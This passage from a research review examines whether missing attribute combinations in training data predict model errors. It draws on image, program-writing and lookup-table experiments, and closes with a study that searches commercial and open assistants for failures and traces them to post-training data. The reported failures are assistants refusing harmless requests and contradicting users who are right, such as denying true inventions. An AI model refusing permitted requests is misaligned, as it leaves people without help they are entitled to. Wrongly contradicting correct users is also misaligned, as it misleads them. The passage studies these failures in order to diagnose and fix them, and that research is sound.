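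### The objection that coverage does not track error

The critics mentioned earlier, who objected that natural inputs are only a tiny part of the space of possible combinations, were originally criticizing a different measure, called neuron coverage. Software testers record which parts of a program a test runs, and by analogy some researchers recorded which of a network's neurons a set of test images activated. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, pointed out that adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network, occur throughout the space that these measures cover. A search for higher coverage may therefore find errors because it produces adversarial examples, and the higher coverage itself may contribute little. In early experiments on natural images, they found no correlation between a test set's neuron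 coverage and the number of errors the network made on it.

Cody and colleagues replied by comparing real inputs with each other, which avoids the problem. They also wrote that their rotated digits "clearly falsify" the finding of no correlation. That goes too far, because Li and colleagues measured neurons and Cody and colleagues measured attributes of the data, so both findings can be true. In their reply, Cody and colleagues also cite the correlation across angles, which depends on training pairs that the test images lack. Their comparison of covered and uncovered images within each angle is better evidence.

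Later work on neuron coverage mostly supports the critics. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* reports that raising neuron coverage led to tests that found fewer defects and looked less natural. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) concludes that many such metrics are insensitive to how well a test suite detects defects. These results are a reason to check any coverage score against actual errors, though they don't show that counting attribute combinations is useless.

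### Leaving out one combination at a time

A result from aerial photographs is in the expected direction. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, describe a classifier of aircraft images that did worse when researchers trained it on Southern California and used it on Northern California, but not when they swapped the regions. The northern images covered 10 percent more of the southern pairs than the southern images did of the northern pairs. This is only one comparison, and the two regions may differ in other ways. In related work that Lanus and Freeman cite, adding a few target images chosen to fill gaps raised accuracy more than adding the same number at random, unlike in the rotated-digit experiment.

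Lanus and Freeman describe creating gaps deliberately to find out which ones matter. Researchers start with a test set containing every combination. They remove one combination from the training data, train a new model from scratch, and compare its results on test images with and without that combination. They repeat this for each combination, keeping the training set's size and everything else the same.

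In satellite images of aircraft, gaps involving image resolution, the type of landscape or the hour of day affected both how many aircraft the model found and how many of its detections were correct. Gaps involving the season affected only how many it found, and gaps involving the camera's maximum angle from vertical affected neither. Weighting all five attributes equally would therefore have flagged some harmless gaps along with the harmful ones.

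This design gives much stronger evidence of cause and effect than sorting errors afterwards, because the researcher chooses which combination is missing. But post-training a large language model once for each of several thousand pairs would be too expensive. Testing a few suspicious pairs on a small model would be more practical, though the small model might respond differently from the large one.

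### How many combinations a network needs

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) controlled how many combinations were missing from the training data. They chose two attributes, such as color and digit, with $n$ values each. Every value appeared in exactly $k$ combinations during training, which left $n(n-k)$ combinations for the test. Other properties, such as position, varied freely. For example, with three colors, three digits and $k = 2$, the network is trained on six of the nine combinations, and each color appears with two of the digits.

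In that small setting, networks trained from scratch recognized nearly everything in the combinations they had seen, but often failed on the other three. Their accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78 percent, to below the one in three expected from guessing. This could happen if a network learned to use color as evidence about the digit. A network that has never seen a red 7 can improve its training score by ruling out 7 whenever it sees red, but it will then get red 7s wrong. This looks like the reliance on a correlated attribute described in the previous section.

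Accuracy on unseen combinations also fell unevenly across attributes. In every dataset, at least one attribute lost only 3 to 17 percent of its accuracy, while others lost far more. A missing combination of color and digit counts as one gap, but it can greatly reduce digit recognition while barely affecting color recognition. For conversations, this suggests checking each part of the behavior separately. An assistant that receives harmful requests when it has tools might still use the tools well but no longer refuse.

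Performance on unseen combinations depended strongly on how many others the network had seen:

| Share of combinations in training | Typical accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| under 10% | no better than chance |
| 25 to 75% | 60 to 80% |
| over 75% | above 90% on most datasets |

These figures are optimistic because Uselis and colleagues selected the best version of each network by its score on the unseen combinations, but they are still good evidence that overall coverage predicts how well a network handles combinations missing from its training data. They are weaker evidence about which particular missing combinations it will get wrong. A missing combination that causes errors in a narrow dataset may be harmless in a varied one, as with the older image generators described earlier.

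Training on four times as many images without adding combinations barely helped. However, Uselis and colleagues ran this test with $k = 1$, where each color appears with only one digit. Color then predicts the digit perfectly, so the network can't learn from extra images whether color or shape makes a picture a 7. A fairer test of quantity would use data in which color doesn't always determine the digit.

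In theory, far fewer combinations could be enough. Uselis and colleagues proved that if a network represents an image as a sum of separate parts, one for each attribute, and those parts are sufficiently independent, then two combinations per level are enough to classify all the rest. With ten colors and ten digits, that is 20 combinations out of 100. Their design links all the levels in a ring, so every missing combination can be reached by adding and subtracting training combinations, as in the work on discrete affine hulls discussed earlier. With only one combination per level ($k = 1$), the levels are not linked, so the missing combinations can't be reached this way. In practice, networks trained from scratch developed clearly additive representations only when trained on more than three quarters of the combinations.

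Pretraining provides some of this structure. Uselis and colleagues trained small classifiers on the outputs of large pretrained vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, while keeping the models themselves fixed. The classifiers did better on unseen combinations than networks trained from scratch, but they still improved as the training data covered more combinations. A follow-up paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), found that pretrained models with more additive representations tended to be more accurate on unseen combinations. So two models with the same gaps in their fine-tuning data could differ in how accurately they handle the missing combinations, and measuring their representations before fine-tuning might predict that difference.

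### Missing pairs, missing triples and the choice of model

The image experiments also help in choosing t, the number of attributes to combine when counting. Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 vision models on six datasets and varied how many attributes a test image shared with its closest match in training. No model did well when the researchers held out whole levels. Results were better when they held out pairs, but models still often did poorly. On two of the datasets, most models were almost perfect when every pair had occurred in training and only larger combinations were missing.

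This result is a reason to begin with pairs. It also fits the theoretical result from the previous section that models can often build a missing triple from pairs they know. The distinction was less clear on the other datasets, and some pairs, such as shape with size, were consistently harder than others.

The same gaps affected different types of network very differently. The table shows how often three networks identified every attribute correctly in images with new combinations. One was a standard ResNet-18, another processed each attribute separately in its first layer, and the third used a separate network for each attribute.

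| Dataset | Standard | Separate first layer | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN (abstract puzzles) | 11% | 66% | 76% |
| CLEVR (scenes of simple objects) | 25% | 54% | 54% |
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 42% | 54% | 71% |
| Cars3D (car models) | 34% | 44% | 47% |

On the puzzles, no one could have told from the list of gaps alone whether to expect 24 percent errors or 89 percent. A count of combinations can at best rank the risks for one kind of model. Predicting a failure rate also requires testing that model.

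Camposampiero and colleagues found that pretrained models generally did worse than models trained from scratch, whereas Uselis and colleagues found the opposite. The two groups used partly different models, and Uselis and colleagues left the pretrained part unchanged while Camposampiero and colleagues fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning on data with gaps could explain the conflicting results by damaging representations that would otherwise have handled new combinations, but neither group tested this directly. If this explanation is right, it is worrying for language models, because post-training usually changes the pretrained model too.

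### Combined failures in models that read images and text

The most recent evidence comes from models closer to today's assistants, but it concerns gaps in testing rather than in training. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) gave four models 1,500 questions about photographs. It damaged each image in 20 ways (five kinds of damage, such as blur, at four strengths each) and each question in 20 ways, such as by adding typing errors. It then tested all 400 combinations of image and question damage.

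Two Qwen models answered 540 and 658 of the questions correctly, both in their original form and with each of the 40 kinds of damage alone. The models got 29 and 26 percent of these questions wrong, respectively, under at least one combination of damage. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90 percent recurred, so chance explains few of them. Passing tests on each attribute separately is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle the attributes together.

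About half a percent of the combined tests failed, and the failures were concentrated in particular questions. If they had been spread evenly and independently over the 540 questions, about 87 percent of the questions would have failed at least once. The kind and strength of damage don't explain the concentration, since every question received every kind and strength. Something about the questions or photographs themselves must matter too, and a list of gaps based only on the types of damage would not include it.

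Covering every pair of attributes was not the best way to find the failures. With 25 combined tests per question, Wan and Wang compared four ways to choose them:

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| To cover every pair of levels | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% | 68% |
| By past failures of other models | 80% | 80% |

The percentages are the share of vulnerable questions that each method found. Covering pairs found more than random choice did, but a simple guess about severity found more than covering pairs, and using records of other models' failures found more still. Among questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14 and 11 percent still failed at some other combination.

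Wan and Wang did not examine the models' training data, so we can't tell whether these failures match gaps in it. But their comparison does provide a baseline that a count of gaps in post-training data would have to beat. A developer could use test results from an earlier assistant to predict where the next one will fail, without labelling any training examples.

### What carries over to text

The finding most likely to carry over to language models is that variety matters more than volume. If a developer has a million refusals in English chat and none elsewhere, the data resembles the narrow image datasets, and adding more English chat refusals would probably help little. Starting with pairs of attributes also seems sensible for text. The percentages are much less likely to carry over, because most of the networks in the controlled experiments learned everything from a single collection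 of simple images, while a language model has already trained on text about most topics, languages and tools before post-training begins.

Most of the controlled experiments also used existing datasets with exact labels for properties such as color and shape. In conversations, the labelling errors described earlier would weaken even a strong link between gaps and failures, and the rotated-digit experiment found only a weak link under nearly ideal conditions.

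In most of these image tasks, the right answer for a new combination also follows from its parts, since a red 7 is still red and still a 7. This isn't always true of conversations. A question about lethal drug doses may call for a helpful answer, and so may a message from a user who has mentioned feeling hopeless, but the right answer is very different when that user asks about lethal doses. A model that combines the parts perfectly could still get this wrong, so some gaps in conversational data may be dangerous even for a model that handles every new pairing of color and shape.

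## Whether gaps predict errors in language tasks

Some language tasks come with an exact record of the parts in each example, so researchers can count missing combinations without a labeller. In most of these tasks, a model turns a sentence into a short program, such as a database query. Several of the models were pretrained, so they resemble today's assistants more than most of the image classifiers did, although writing a program is very different from holding a conversation.

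### The tests that made the problem measurable

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands paired with actions. For example, the command "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. After training on a random 80 percent of the commands, the best network got 99.8 percent of the others right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" as a single-word command and on every command built from the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run left". On new commands that contained "jump", the best network was right 1.2 percent of the time.

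In the same experiment with "turn left", accuracy was 90 percent. "Turn left" also appeared only by itself in the training commands, but its action occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left". Counting missing combinations in the commands alone would have given the two gaps the same score. Accuracy on "jump" rose to 38 percent with 8 combined commands in the training data, 78 percent with 16 and 88 percent with 32.

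Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, built a larger test called CFQ from 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, each paired with a database query. They call the basic rules that generate a question atoms, and combinations of these rules compounds. They divided the questions so that atoms were about equally common in the training and test sets while compounds differed as much as possible. Their measure of the difference is compound divergence:

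$$D_C = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{0.1}\, q_k^{0.9}$$

Here $p_k$ is compound $k$'s share of the compounds in the training set, after a weighting that avoids double counting, and $q_k$ is its share in the test set. A divergence of 0 means that the shares are identical, and 1 means that the sets have no compounds in common. Because the exponent on $p_k$ is small, whether a compound occurs in training matters more than how often it occurs. Suppose there are only two compounds, and one makes up 99 percent of the test set. If the training set lacks it, the divergence is 0.98. If it makes up 1 percent of the training set, the divergence falls to 0.36.

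Three kinds of network answered 97 to 99 percent of questions correctly after a random split, but only 15 to 19 percent when compound divergence was as high as possible. Across splits, the correlation between compound divergence and accuracy had an $R^2$ of 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.11 to 0.22 for differences in length. But compound divergence is a single number for a whole test set, so a developer can't use it to identify which questions a network will answer correctly. On one of the most difficult splits, the networks still got 29 to 37 percent of the questions right.

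### Predicting failure one example at a time

Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, tried to predict individual failures. They fine-tuned four pretrained models (two sizes each of T5 and BART) on five datasets, counting the computer-generated and human-written versions of Overnight as two. No program in a test set appeared in the matching training set.

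All four models succeeded or failed together on 75 to 87 percent of the test examples. If models with the same accuracy had failed at random, they would have agreed on 16 to 57 percent. Difficulty therefore depended mostly on the example and the training data. This is more encouraging than the image results, where different types of network handled the same gaps very differently. However, T5 and BART are quite similar, which may explain some of the agreement.

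To predict which examples would be hard, Bogin and colleagues drew each program as a tree, with every function above its inputs. A local structure is a small connected piece of this tree, with two to four symbols, such as "or" directly above "exists". Their rule is that an example is hard if its program contains a local structure that is missing from the training programs and is not similar to any structure they contain:

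$$\text{easiness}(u) = \min_{s \in S_u}\; \max_{s' \in S_{\text{train}}} \text{sim}(s, s')$$

$S_u$ is the set of local structures in the test program $u$, and $S_{\text{train}}$ is the set of those in all the training programs. The formula finds the closest training match for each structure in $u$, then takes the worst of these matches. Identical structures have a similarity of 1. If two structures have the same shape and differ in only one symbol, their similarity depends on how often the two differing symbols have the same neighbors. Otherwise, the similarity is 0.

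In an example adapted from Bogin and colleagues, the symbols "exists" and "most" both occur under "and" and under "or" in the training programs. Only "find" occurs below "exists", while both "find" and "filter" occur below "most". The two symbols share all their neighbors above and half of those below, so their similarity is 0.75, ignoring neighbors to the left and right. When a user asks whether there is a white dog, the correct program needs "exists" above "filter". The training programs lack that pair but contain "most" above "filter". If this is the closest match and everything else in the program is familiar, the easiness is 0.75. If the program also had a structure whose best match scored 0.1, the easiness would be 0.1.

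The table shows the AUROC for this rule and for simpler predictors.

| Predictor | COVR | Overnight, generated | Overnight, human-written | Schema2QA | ATIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local structures, best size | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Structures of two symbols | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| The same, ignoring similarity | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Symbols next to each other in the text | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
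| Program length | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

These scores are much higher than the 0.52 to 0.59 implied by the rotated-digit experiment. Length predicted errors no better than guessing. The rule also worked fairly well for an older type of network on every dataset except Schema2QA, where the AUROC fell to 0.61.

The scores may still overstate how well the rule predicts errors. The top row uses whichever structure size worked best on each dataset. Bogin and colleagues also pooled test examples across many training sets (124 for COVR), so some of the AUROC may come from distinguishing easy splits from hard ones. A developer with a single training set might get a lower score.

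Taking similarity into account raised the AUROC by 0.08 on COVR but by about 0.02 or less elsewhere. A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that a gap is much less harmful when the training data includes something similar. When Bogin and colleagues removed a parent-child structure and everything similar to it from training, average accuracy on the affected programs was 20 percent for COVR and 8 percent for Overnight. When they removed only a random half of the similar structures, accuracy was 93 and 39 percent. Holding out whole program templates at random gave 95 and 54 percent.

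The errors also tended to occur at the pairs missing from training. On the COVR question of whether there are more dogs than white animals or there is a dog, all four models wrote the correct program until they had to put "exists" under "or", one of the missing pairs, and then each wrote a different wrong symbol. Among wrong COVR programs where the correct answer had a missing pair, the first error came at such a pair 76.5 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 45 percent on the other datasets.

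Easiness, averaged over a test set, correlated with accuracy at 0.79 on COVR and 0.84 on Overnight, compared with 0.36 and 0.60 for a version of compound divergence. Bogin and colleagues also chose training examples that contained local structures the training set still lacked. On nearly all datasets and training set sizes, this matched or beat choosing the same number of examples at random, unlike choosing uncovered images in the rotated-digit experiment.

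### When a model can work out a missing combination

Shared neighbors are only indirect evidence that two parts are interchangeable. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, use a stricter test based on results. They trained transformers on tasks made from random lookup tables, so the models could not rely on general knowledge. In the simplest task, the input is three symbols. The first two determine a hidden intermediate result, and this result and the third symbol determine the answer:

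$$t = f_2\big(f_1(x_1, x_2),\, x_3\big)$$

Suppose that in the training data, AB and CD lead to the same answer when followed by E, and also when followed by F. A model could learn to treat AB and CD as interchangeable. If the training data also include the answer to ABG, the model can then use that answer for CDG. Chang and colleagues define an unseen input as within $k$-coverage if a chain of such swaps connects it to a training example and at least $k$ shared contexts support each swap. CDG is within 2-coverage because AB and CD share two contexts, E and F.

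With 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples were enough to connect every test input whose individual steps had occurred in training, assuming one shared context was enough for each swap. In practice, one was not enough, and even with 10,000 examples, a GPT-2 model learned inputs with few supporting contexts slowly and did much better on those with many. On inputs that no chain of swaps could reach, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long the model trained. Calling a combination missing therefore leaves out how much evidence the rest of the data provide about it.

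In another task, the second symbol also affected the last step directly. AB and CD may then not be interchangeable even if they lead to the same intermediate result, because B and D may affect the last step differently. Under the normal training schedule, models did not fully learn this task even from 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations. Writing out the intermediate result helped but did not solve the problem. Many attributes of conversations probably also have several effects. A medical topic, for example, can affect both whether a request is risky and what a good answer should include.

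A new combination may also require no new behavior if it is equivalent to one in the training data. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of text operations, such as sorting letters or keeping only vowels, and tested them on new sequences. Some sequences are equivalent. For example, sorting a word and then keeping its most frequent letter gives the same result as doing these steps in the opposite order. Models trained only on final results got almost no test answers right when none of the test sequences had an equivalent in training, and about 80 percent right when all of them did.

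Accuracy on sequences with no equivalent in training depended heavily on the definition of "equivalent". Pruthi and colleagues normally counted two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same result on at least 1 percent of inputs. Under this rule, accuracy on sequences with no equivalent in training was 4 percent. When they required agreement on 95 percent of inputs, it was 84 percent. Under the stricter rule, many sequences counted as new even though they were partly similar to training sequences, and the models had apparently learned from the similarity.

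Pruthi and colleagues also measured module coverage, meaning how well the positions and neighbors of each operation in training match those in the test. For positions, the mismatch is

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_i q_{ij} \ln \frac{q_{ij}}{p_{ij}}$$

where $k$ is now the length of the sequence, and $p_{ij}$ and $q_{ij}$ are the shares of training and test sequences with operation $i$ in position $j$. An operation that comes first in 3 percent of training sequences and 30 percent of test sequences adds 0.69 to the inner sum. If it never comes first in training, the mismatch is infinite. Accuracy fell steadily as this mismatch grew, even for models that learned to write out every intermediate result. When the operations were random lookup tables, changes in how often two operations were adjacent did little harm until some pairs were missing altogether.

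Some evidence suggests that equivalence also matters for larger models and real code. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of coding problems. Training on some solutions to a problem greatly improved accuracy on other solutions to the same problem, while training only on solutions to other problems helped little. The solutions differed in other ways too, so equivalence may not be the only reason for the improvement.

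A post-training set might lack both weapons requests in Swahili and tool tasks that are partly harmful. Refusing a weapons request in Swahili might require the same behavior as refusing one in English. But a partly harmful tool task may require the assistant to do the safe steps and decline the rest, a behavior that may not appear anywhere in its training data. A coverage count counts both gaps equally, although the second is probably harder for the assistant to handle.

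### When an example of the combination is not enough

The opposite problem occurs when a combination is present but a simpler rule explains it. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write programs that transform colored grids. Each prompt showed three grids before and after the transformation. The training set had 450 one-step programs and 100 two-step programs, and they varied only the kind of two-step examples.

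Some two-step programs have the same effect as a single step. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally rotates it by 180 degrees. Other programs need both steps, but the examples in the prompt can fail to show this. If every grid in the prompt is symmetric, a mirror step changes nothing, so the examples also fit a program without it. The table shows how often the model solved a new two-step task at least once in 64 attempts.

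| Two-step training programs | Grids chosen to rule out one-step answers | Grids not chosen this way |
|---|---|---|
| Really need two steps | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Equivalent to one step | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Counting examples would give all four datasets the same coverage, because each has 100 two-step examples. The same problem could arise when a developer fills the empty box in the opening example. If every harmful tool request the developer adds mentions a bomb, the assistant could learn to refuse only tool requests that mention bombs, and it would still send the scam email even though the box is full.

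Ma and Anand found that the harm from reducible examples was gradual. Replacing a quarter of the good two-step examples with reducible ones lowered the success rate to 13.4 percent in the main experiment, while replacing all of them lowered it to about 1 percent. Increasing the number of good examples from 100 to 250 raised the success rate to 33.6 percent. However, a model trained on 250 two-step examples succeeded on only 2.2 percent of three-step tasks. This result is a reason not to assume, as some of the image results suggested, that a model can handle any triple once it has seen all the pairs.

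Reinforcement learning did not fill the gap. A model trained only on one-step programs solved at most 1 percent of two-step tasks after reinforcement learning. When the starting model had already learned two-step programs, reinforcement learning raised success within 64 attempts by about 2 percentage points, but the advantage over the starting model disappeared when both had 512 attempts. Ma and Anand suggest that results may differ when pretraining has already taught the relevant skills.

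That may be why the effect was smaller in ordinary language. On questions that require information from two passages, training on questions that needed both gave a score of 0.791 for overlap with the correct answer. Training on supposedly two-passage questions that one passage could answer gave 0.752, and single-passage questions gave 0.733.

### Whether larger models close the gap

*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes early work by Qiu and colleagues in which larger fine-tuned models generally did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse, at turning new kinds of sentences into programs.

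More recent experiments suggest that scale can help if the training data are suitable. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained simple networks on artificial tasks, each combining a few modules from a larger set. Larger networks and more training tasks improved performance on new combinations, and the number of training tasks required grew more slowly than the number of possible ones. Performance suffered if a module was absent from training or if a few modules were rare, but not if a few were especially common. It also suffered if the modules formed separate groups that never mixed. Redhardt and colleagues proved that in this case, different rules can fit exactly the same training data.

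With suitable data, a model may need few combinations. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025), a transformer trained on about 122 tasks to write out its intermediate steps solved some 6,400 new tasks with over 95 percent accuracy. Every task used the same simple operation, parity, which means working out whether a count is odd or even.

Size helped less in the lookup-table experiments. Chang and colleagues found that the data needed for the basic task grew roughly as the number of symbols to the power 2.26, so doubling the symbols required almost five times as much data. This growth rate stayed about the same for models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Ma and Anand found that, given the same 100 good examples, success rose modestly from 17.0 percent with 4 billion parameters to 25.4 percent with 32 billion. Without good examples, larger models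 still solved almost no two-step tasks. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that larger models, including a pretrained one, still learned addition in an order unlike the usual human procedure.

All of these models are far smaller than the leading assistants, which may have learned many combinations during pretraining. The results suggest developers shouldn't assume a larger model will make gaps harmless, especially when the gaps involve behavior the model did not learn during pretraining.

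### Measuring similarity in conversations

These experiments are a good reason to count similarity as well as presence, but the rule for programs can't be copied to conversations unchanged. For example, in the earlier dataset of four conversations, the only weapons request is in English chat and the cooking requests are in English with a tool call or code, so the combination of weapons and a tool call is missing.

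Bogin and colleagues' measure would compare weapons with cooking by the languages and formats each occurs with. The two topics share their only language but no format, so their similarity is 0.5. The closest match for the missing pair, weapons with a tool call, is then cooking with a tool call. In a program, a similar structure usually helps the model write the missing one, but here the closest conversation teaches the wrong behavior, because the assistant should complete the cooking task and refuse the weapons one.

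A score for conversations should therefore compare the assistant's behavior as well as the attributes the requests share. Chang and colleagues' definition suggests a way to do this. If the assistant refuses both weapons and fraud requests in many of the same settings, and also refuses fraud requests with tools, this is evidence that it should refuse weapons requests with tools. The evidence is stronger when the two topics share more settings. The four conversations provide no such evidence because no two topics occur with the same format and language.

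It is also much easier to define the parts of a program. Keysers and colleagues could count compounds exactly because their software recorded which of its 443 rules it used to write each question. There is only one way to split a program into symbols, and a computer can run two programs on a thousand inputs to check whether they do the same thing. Even so, Ma and Anand's first check missed that about 10 percent of their three-step training programs had shorter equivalents.

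Conversations have no such list of rules, so someone has to judge whether two requests call for the same behavior. Redhardt and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell what training data would be sufficient because the process behind real-world data is mostly unknown. Natural wording can make errors harder to predict even when the parts are known exactly. When people rephrased the computer-generated questions in Overnight, the programs and the splits stayed the same, but the best AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.78 and lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

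## Unwanted habits traced to lopsided post-training data

Researchers can start with a strange habit in a finished assistant and look for its source in the training data, rather than counting combinations first. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this for an open model and showed by experiment that one such habit depended on a lopsided set of about 250 examples.

Developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, such as a set of coding problems and a set of requests to refuse. Each chunk has a purpose but also incidental features, such as formal wording or a fixed way of asking a question. A model can learn to respond to these features instead of to what the user needs, and so apply a useful behavior, such as correcting people or solving riddles, where it doesn't fit. Murray and colleagues call this chunky post-training. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5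 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about accidentally locking their son in his room as a riddle.

### Searching for failures with SURF

SURF is a program that looks for prompts that cause a particular failure. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose training data are secret. The user writes a rubric describing the failure, such as contradicting someone who is right. SURF then combines attributes from a large pool of short descriptions like "The query is in Russian", which a language model extracted from the fine-tuning prompts of an open model, Tülu 3. Each round has three steps:

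1. SURF draws up to five attributes for each of about 360 new prompts, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them.
2. The model under test answers, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 by how badly it violates the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
3. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far and uses them to decide which attributes to draw more often.

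The weight of an attribute $a$ in the next round is

$$w(a) = \sum_j s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

where the sum runs over the stored prompts, $s_j$ is the score of prompt $j$, $A_j$ is its set of attributes, and the last factor is 1 if $a$ is among them and 0 otherwise. Suppose the store holds a formally worded prompt with several "if" clauses, which scored 90, and a formally worded prompt in Dutch, which scored 60. Formal wording gets a weight of 150, "if" clauses 90 and Dutch 60, so SURF draws them 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time.

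The formula weights each attribute separately, but a failure may require two together. If the failure occurs only with formal Dutch, the search will draw "formal" and "Dutch" often enough to find more cases, but the weights won't show that the failure requires both.

Murray and colleagues searched for five failures: writing code that nobody asked for, analyzing a problem while ignoring the user's distress, using needless mathematics, contradicting a user who is right, and refusing a harmless request. The table shows what percentage of each search's 75 final outputs violated the rubric.

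| Model | Refusal | Contradiction | Analysis | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These percentages are much higher than failure rates would be in ordinary use. A typical search runs 15 loops in parallel for 5 to 15 rounds each, so it tries between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts and reports 75 of the highest-scoring ones. A figure of 100 means the search found many harmless requests that the model refuses, but these could still be a tiny share of all harmless requests. Tülu 3 has the highest figure in three of the five columns, perhaps partly because the attributes came from its own training prompts.

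Murray and colleagues reworded each of the top 45 prompts from nine searches 20 times and collected 100 answers to every version. Except in the search for needless mathematics, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. Adding the system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models made failures much rarer but did not eliminate them.

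Some failures also depend on differences in wording that no sensible attribute would capture. Haiku 4.5 rejected the sum in all 20 tries when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and in none when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" A labeller would almost certainly give both questions the same labels.

### Tracing a failure to training data with TURF

Finding the cause of a failure requires the training data, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published all of it for Tülu 3, including the 940,000 fine-tuning examples that an earlier section used to illustrate labelling. Murray and colleagues built a second program, TURF, to search these examples for prompts and answers that could have taught a given failure.

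A language model first lists ten attributes of the prompt and ten of the answer for every training example. TURF then converts these attributes into embeddings and groups the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same attribute.

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or less and without code, and the model writes a long answer full of code. One language model describes this answer without seeing the rubric. A second model, which sees the rubric, picks the descriptions that best explain the failure, such as "provides extensive code examples". Murray and colleagues used two models because a single model that saw both the answer and the rubric tended to write descriptions like "didn't follow instructions", which only repeat the rubric.

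TURF then retrieves the 1,000 answer descriptions in the training data that are most similar to the chosen one, and counts how many of the corresponding prompts belong to each cluster. For the mergesort failure, "mentions a programming concept" had 847 hits, "mentions Python" had 312 and "is in Korean" had 3. TURF reports whichever of the failing prompt's attributes has the most hits as the likely trigger.

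Hit counts can mislead anyone looking for gaps, because they depend on how common the prompt attribute is overall. Tülu's data are 95 percent English, so an attribute for English would have about 950 hits for almost any behavior. The frequency comparison described earlier, between examples with and without the behavior, would correct for this.

The correction can also make a small count look more important. Tülu 3 sometimes attributes other companies' models to Ai2. TURF traced this to questions about who created an AI model, which had only 212 hits in 1,000. But the data contain 220 prompts about Tülu's own identity, or 0.02 percent of the total, so the count is roughly 900 times what their share of the data would suggest.

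### True inventions that Tülu 3 denies

The clearest case involves questions about inventions. Tülu 3's post-training data include coconot, a set of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. In around 250 of them, the user asks when someone invented something they did not invent. For example, the training answer to "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" is that he did not. After training, if a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 may wrongly answer that he didn't.

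| | The person did not invent it | The person invented it |
|---|---|---|
| "When did X invent Y?" | about 250 rejections | apparently few examples |
| Other questions | many rejections in coconot | – |

As in this report's opening example, two rules fit the attribute combinations present in the data. A model could learn to reject false claims, or to reject any question of the form "When did X invent Y?" Murray and colleagues don't report how many invention questions with true premises the data contains, so we can't tell whether there are none or only a few.

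To test whether the imbalance matters, they trained models on different numbers of questions about false inventions, which the training answers reject, and true ones, which the answers accept. Removing the rejections or adding true cases made the models deny true inventions less often. Every version still rejected over 90 percent of the false inventions, so they could correct the imbalance without losing the intended behavior.

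When Murray and colleagues repeated the experiment with the invention questions but left coconot out of the mix, the models had a lower background rate of contradicting true claims. An analyst who looked only at the box for invention questions would miss this influence from thousands of other examples.

This evidence bears much more directly on the report's question than the experiments on images and programs, because the data are a real post-training set, the failure occurs in a finished assistant, and changing the data for the suspected attribute combination changes the failure. However, it concerns only one habit, and the models in the experiment did not go through the full reinforcement learning that Tülu 3 received.

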